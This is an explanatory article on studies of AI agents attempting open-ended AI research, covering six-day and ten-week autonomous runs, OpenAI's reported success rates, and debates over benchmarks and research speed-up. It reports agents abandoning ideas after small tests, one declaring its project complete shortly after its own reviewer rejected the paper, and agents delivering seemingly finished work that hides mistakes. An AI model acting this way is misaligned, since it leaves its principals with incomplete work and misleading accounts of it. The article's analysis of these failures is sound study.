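They chose this method because the usual ones have limitations. A benchmark with automatic scoring can include only questions whose answers a program can check. Blind peer review can handle open questions, but it is inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. A developer can also submit many machine-written papers and announce only the one that is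 accepted.

One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control those personas. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data that a tabular model was built for. The two papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set budgets they thought were sufficient.

The agents ran in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. They could check their remaining time and money at any moment, hand work to subagents (copies of the model with their own instructions), and request a review from a subagent that saw only the finished PDF.

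The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired faulty GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and got outside reviews by email. Only one bug, in the scaffold, needed a person to fix it. Before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

### Early retreat from ambitious ideas

After pilot runs in which agents settled on an approach too soon, Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough. The instruction didn't help much. The agent on the personas question planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours, but after five hours it had seen some positive results from the first and settled on it.

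The other agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours. With over 100 hours left, it began arguing that no such detector could work and never changed its approach again. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed its paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed tests.

Both agents began with their most ambitious idea and tested it on small or artificial datasets. A small experiment can easily miss a real effect, so the agents discarded their best ideas first. Suppose two of six ideas would work, and a small experiment has a 30% chance of detecting a working idea. An agent that drops every idea after one failed test will discard both good ones 49% of the time. With experiments large enough to detect a working idea 80% of the time, it would discard both only 4% of the time.

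The agents' reviewing subagents never recommended acceptance, and often raised the same objections as the human reviewers. For example, David Africa wrote that the persona traits looked hand-picked, and the agent's final review of its own paper had used the same word. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Neither used its option to start again with a new subagent that knew nothing of the failed approach.

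The agents failed to produce good research, and the evidence doesn't show that they could recognise it, as Kirgis and colleagues point out. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

### Money and time left over

Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 model budget unspent. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues think agents have a poor sense of what they can do in an hour because they learned from text written by people. Seven hours is barely enough for a person to revise a paper, but an agent could read and edit it hundreds of times in that period.

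A rerun of the second question went wrong in the opposite way. It used GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold, with a loop that restarted the agent whenever it stopped with time and money left. The agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours unused. It spent most of the money testing hypotheses and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper.

On the same question, GPT-5.6 Sol spent about $60 an hour, while Opus 4.8 spent less than $10. A six-hour test would have revealed neither problem, since both agents would have had plenty of money left at the end.

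### Whether more time would have helped

Kirgis and colleagues doubt that several more weeks would have changed the outcome. The agents didn't use the time they had, and the reviewers objected to the choice of experiments and data, not to their number. The study also included a small test of this. By the original five-day deadline, both agents had submitted drafts that their own reviewers rated "Weak Reject" and had listed what they would do with more time. The researchers therefore added a day, but both papers still failed.

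The agent on the personas question, however, used the extra day for a nine-hour test of a new method, its boldest step since the first day. The test failed, but the decision to try it suggests that an agent may take more risks once it has a finished draft to fall back on. The design may also have made the agents more cautious, because they had to hand in a paper and couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing.

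More reasoning did help. In pilot runs with reasoning switched off, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and wrote papers so poor that the researchers didn't send them to the authors. If this trend continues, newer models may avoid some of the same mistakes with the time limit unchanged.

There was no human baseline, and nobody has shown what an expert could do with one of these questions in six days. The original papers took months and far more GPU time. An expert might also have failed to write an acceptable paper, but it's hard to imagine one settling on a weak result on the first day and polishing it for the rest of the week.

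### How far to trust the two rejections

The sample was small (five runs, including the pilots), the review was not blind, and the reviewers may have preferred their own way of answering the question.

That preference probably doesn't explain the rejections. Both reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas, and each found something of minor interest in the results. Some faults don't depend on taste either. Both papers broke the conference's nine-page limit, which would have ruled them out before review. The personas paper had no figures in its main text and cited 16 works, compared with 52 in the authors' own paper.

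The scaffold is a more serious worry. The bug in OpenClaw forced 14 restarts in one run and five in the other, and the agent lost some of its memory of the project each time. Kirgis and colleagues argue that this mattered little, because the run with more restarts was no worse. That is weak evidence, since there were only two runs and they were on different questions. The rerun in Codex is better evidence, because it reproduced most of the failures with a different scaffold and model.

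AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the team, acknowledges another possible bias: its authors are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They recruited collaborators with other views, released their logs, and hope to include outright opponents next time. A reader argues in a comment below the essay that keeping track of goals, dividing up a budget and deciding when work is good enough are largely the scaffold's job. PaperBench's experience with IterativeAgent makes this a reasonable objection. After the pilots, the researchers asked another model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the scaffold, but its changes didn't address the main problems.

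### Ten weeks on one design problem

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes a much longer run, in which one agent tried for about ten weeks to design a network for recognising images. Such networks often compare different parts of an image, but this one could compare only its channels, the features it computes across the whole image. The usual techniques don't apply to such a network, so the agent couldn't just follow a known design.

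In each cycle, the agent read its research log, proposed one change, edited the code, submitted a training job to a shared cluster and ended its turn. When the job finished, a signal restarted the agent, and it recorded the result. It kept the change if accuracy had improved and otherwise undid it. It tested about 100 ideas this way and turned a weak starting design into a strong one on small images. On ImageNet-1K, a much larger collection, the final design was usable but fell short of the best published networks.

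Progress was very uneven. The first idea produced roughly 80% of the total gain on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. The agent later tried dozens of ideas with little success before it began to improve again. A run that ended after the first successful experiment would have had a CIFAR-10 score close to the final one, but it would not have shown how the agent behaved when it was stuck.

Safdar and Saadeldin blame much of the slow stretch on their own rule for keeping changes. Suppose one change lowers accuracy by a point but allows a second change that raises it by three. The rule undoes the first change before the agent can try the second. Such a rule favors small, safe ideas, which are mostly what the agent proposed. The agent also became more cautious than the rule required after a bold idea failed.

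People stepped in at several points:

| Stage | What people did |
|---|---|
| Phase 1 | wrote the research brief; later told the agent to end its turn instead of checking the job queue |
| After phase 1 | gave it access to published research and allowed changes to the code |
| Before phase 2 | allowed a larger network, chose harder data and told it to retune the training |
| During phase 2 | pointed out that progress had stalled and asked for structural ideas; made it reread its whole log at each session |
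| Before phase 3 | required bold ideas and suggested five directions |
| Phase 3 | switched to ImageNet-1K and ended the project after 18 more ideas |

Safdar and Saadeldin call these interventions strategic and stress that the agent made every tactical decision, such as which experiment to run next. That is accurate, but Kirgis and colleagues' agents got the strategic decisions wrong. In Safdar and Saadeldin's study, people noticed that the agent was stuck and told it to look elsewhere. When they suggested five directions, the agent's later ideas included versions of all five.

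Safdar and Saadeldin conclude that their workflow mattered at least as much as the agent's ability, while Kirgis and colleagues mostly blame the agents, which had the tools to start again and didn't use them. Neither study can settle this. The agent in the ten-week run recovered when it gained access to published research, but other parts of the workflow changed at the same time, and no second agent was kept on the old rules for comparison. Running the same agent on the same problem with a different rule for keeping changes would be a direct test.

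### Waiting for experiments

Most of an agent's time on a project like this can pass while a training job runs or waits in a queue. Safdar and Saadeldin count about 130 substantial training runs and 2,400 GPU-hours, but their totals don't separate training from waiting. Half of the runs took at least about two and a half hours each, and the longest took six days, so training filled at least roughly 300 of the 1,680 hours in ten weeks, or 18%. The true share is probably a good deal higher, because several other runs also lasted for days.

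The agent ended its turn after each submission, so it used no tokens while it waited, but a time limit would have counted the wait. A twelve-hour limit would have allowed at most four runs of median length, one after another, and would have ruled out the six-day run.

The researchers let the agent run only one job at a time so that it could tell which change had caused which result. Running several at once would have saved time, and a person on a tight deadline would probably do that. Choosing between the two approaches is part of planning research, but an agent with time for only four experiments hardly faces that choice.

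### Research work inside OpenAI

Researchers set up these long runs as experiments to study agents. AI companies also have records of agents working on ordinary research tasks, and the success rates OpenAI published come from such records. In October, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, at least twice the rates in March. Outsiders can't check these figures.

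These figures are also estimates. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that the hours are a guess at how long a person would have taken, since nobody timed a person on the same work. Whether a task succeeded is also a judgment. In an earlier report, from September, OpenAI explained that another AI agent classified each task, and that the results covered only tasks whose outcome it could determine. OpenAI has since updated its method, so the details may differ for the November figures.

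Leaving out unclear cases can make a reported success rate quite inaccurate. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are unclear, the rate without the unclear tasks is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Unclear cases may well be common in research, where it can take weeks to learn whether a result holds up.

The September report also shows how much it matters whether an agent works without help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that could do work that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with the rate of intervention, because OpenAI's definition of an intern includes human direction.

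OpenAI warned that some of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports. This effect could be large, because agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. If monitoring made up a fifth of the tasks and serving code the rest, the overall success rate would be about 36%. If monitoring rose to three fifths, the rate would be about 57%, even if the agents had not improved. Changes in delegation can also lower the rate, since researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work.

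The weaknesses OpenAI's staff describe resemble those in the longer experiments. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists research judgment and experiment planning among them, and adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Infobae reports that the researchers who did the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, and one said his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. These are recollections from a few people, but they suggest that the division between people's ideas and agents' work is already changing.

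### Whether benchmarks overstate ability

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that benchmarks overstate what agents can do at work. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Forecasts based on METR's chart give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long at the same success rate. The OpenAI estimate already includes an upward adjustment for vague or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

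In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) gives reasons to expect some gap. At work, a task may depend on other people's tasks, its goal may change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether it was done well.

But the size of Naam's gap depends on what he compares. The factor of 33 is based on an extrapolation from a general index of AI capabilities, not on a horizon that METR measured. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview is three to four hours, or 11 to 15 times the OpenAI figure, though Mythos Preview is an older model from a different company. Naam also accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster than the people whose times METR uses. If OpenAI's estimates assume an expert, that alone could explain much of the difference, although he is right that it wouldn't explain the full factor of 33.

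The best evidence on the other side comes from METR's earlier investigation of Anthropic. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's main conclusion that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the speedup. Naam replies that two economists attribute much of the speedup to higher spending, and that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from the published report. Outsiders therefore can't weigh the claim properly.

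Both sides could be largely right, because an agent can speed up research even if it usually fails at long tasks. Suppose a researcher gives an agent six-hour tasks and needs one hour to explain each task and check the result. At the 13% success rate of March, she would lose about 13 minutes per task on average. At October's 35%, she would save more than an hour. (The one hour is invented, and mistakes in work that looks finished could push it much higher.)

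The same goes for a whole laboratory. If agents make a share p of the work s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before,

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

This formula, known as Amdahl's law, underlies the warning in AI as Normal Technology that speeding up some parts of research even a hundredfold may do little to speed up the whole. If agents made half of the work 100 times as fast, research overall would be 1.98 times as fast. Anthropic's pace could therefore double even if agents contributed nothing to the other half, which might include choosing questions and judging results. Agents could not raise the pace much further without getting better at that half.

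### What fits into a short run

A limit of a few hours can test some parts of research well and others hardly at all:

| Part of research | Can a limit of a few hours test it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and proposing first ideas | yes | reviewers found the first hypotheses of Opus 4.8 close to their own |
| Writing and debugging code | mostly | o1 earned most of its PaperBench score in the first hour |
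| Running first experiments | yes, if they are short | half of the training runs in the ten-week project took about two and a half hours or less |
| Dropping a line of work that has failed | no | neither Opus 4.8 agent changed its approach in its last 100 hours |
| Judging whether the evidence is good enough | only in part | both agents rejected ideas after small tests, with time left for larger ones |
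| Planning around long experiments | no | the longest training run in the ten-week project took six days |

Both Opus 4.8 agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, so a twelve-hour run would have included that decision. But the decision would have looked sensible, because an agent with two hours left has good reason to drop an ambitious idea and write up something modest. Only the days the agents then left unused showed that they hadn't been short of time.

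A short run can also make persistence look better than it is. An agent that spends a whole six-hour run on one idea seems focused, but if it is still working on that idea at hour 100, it seems stuck. The IterativeAgent scaffold doesn't help with this, because it prevents agents from ending a run early and so can't show whether they would stop at the right time.

Long runs are expensive to carry out and slow to study. The shadow evaluations team spent over a hundred hours reading the logs of a handful of runs. An evaluator could save much of this time by starting an agent in the middle of a project, with a log of 60 hours of work on a failing idea, and seeing within a few hours whether it continues or starts again. Such a test could cover dozens of projects instead of two. However, an agent may find it easier to abandon someone else's failed idea than one it has been developing for days, so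 the test would leave out one possible cause of the problem.
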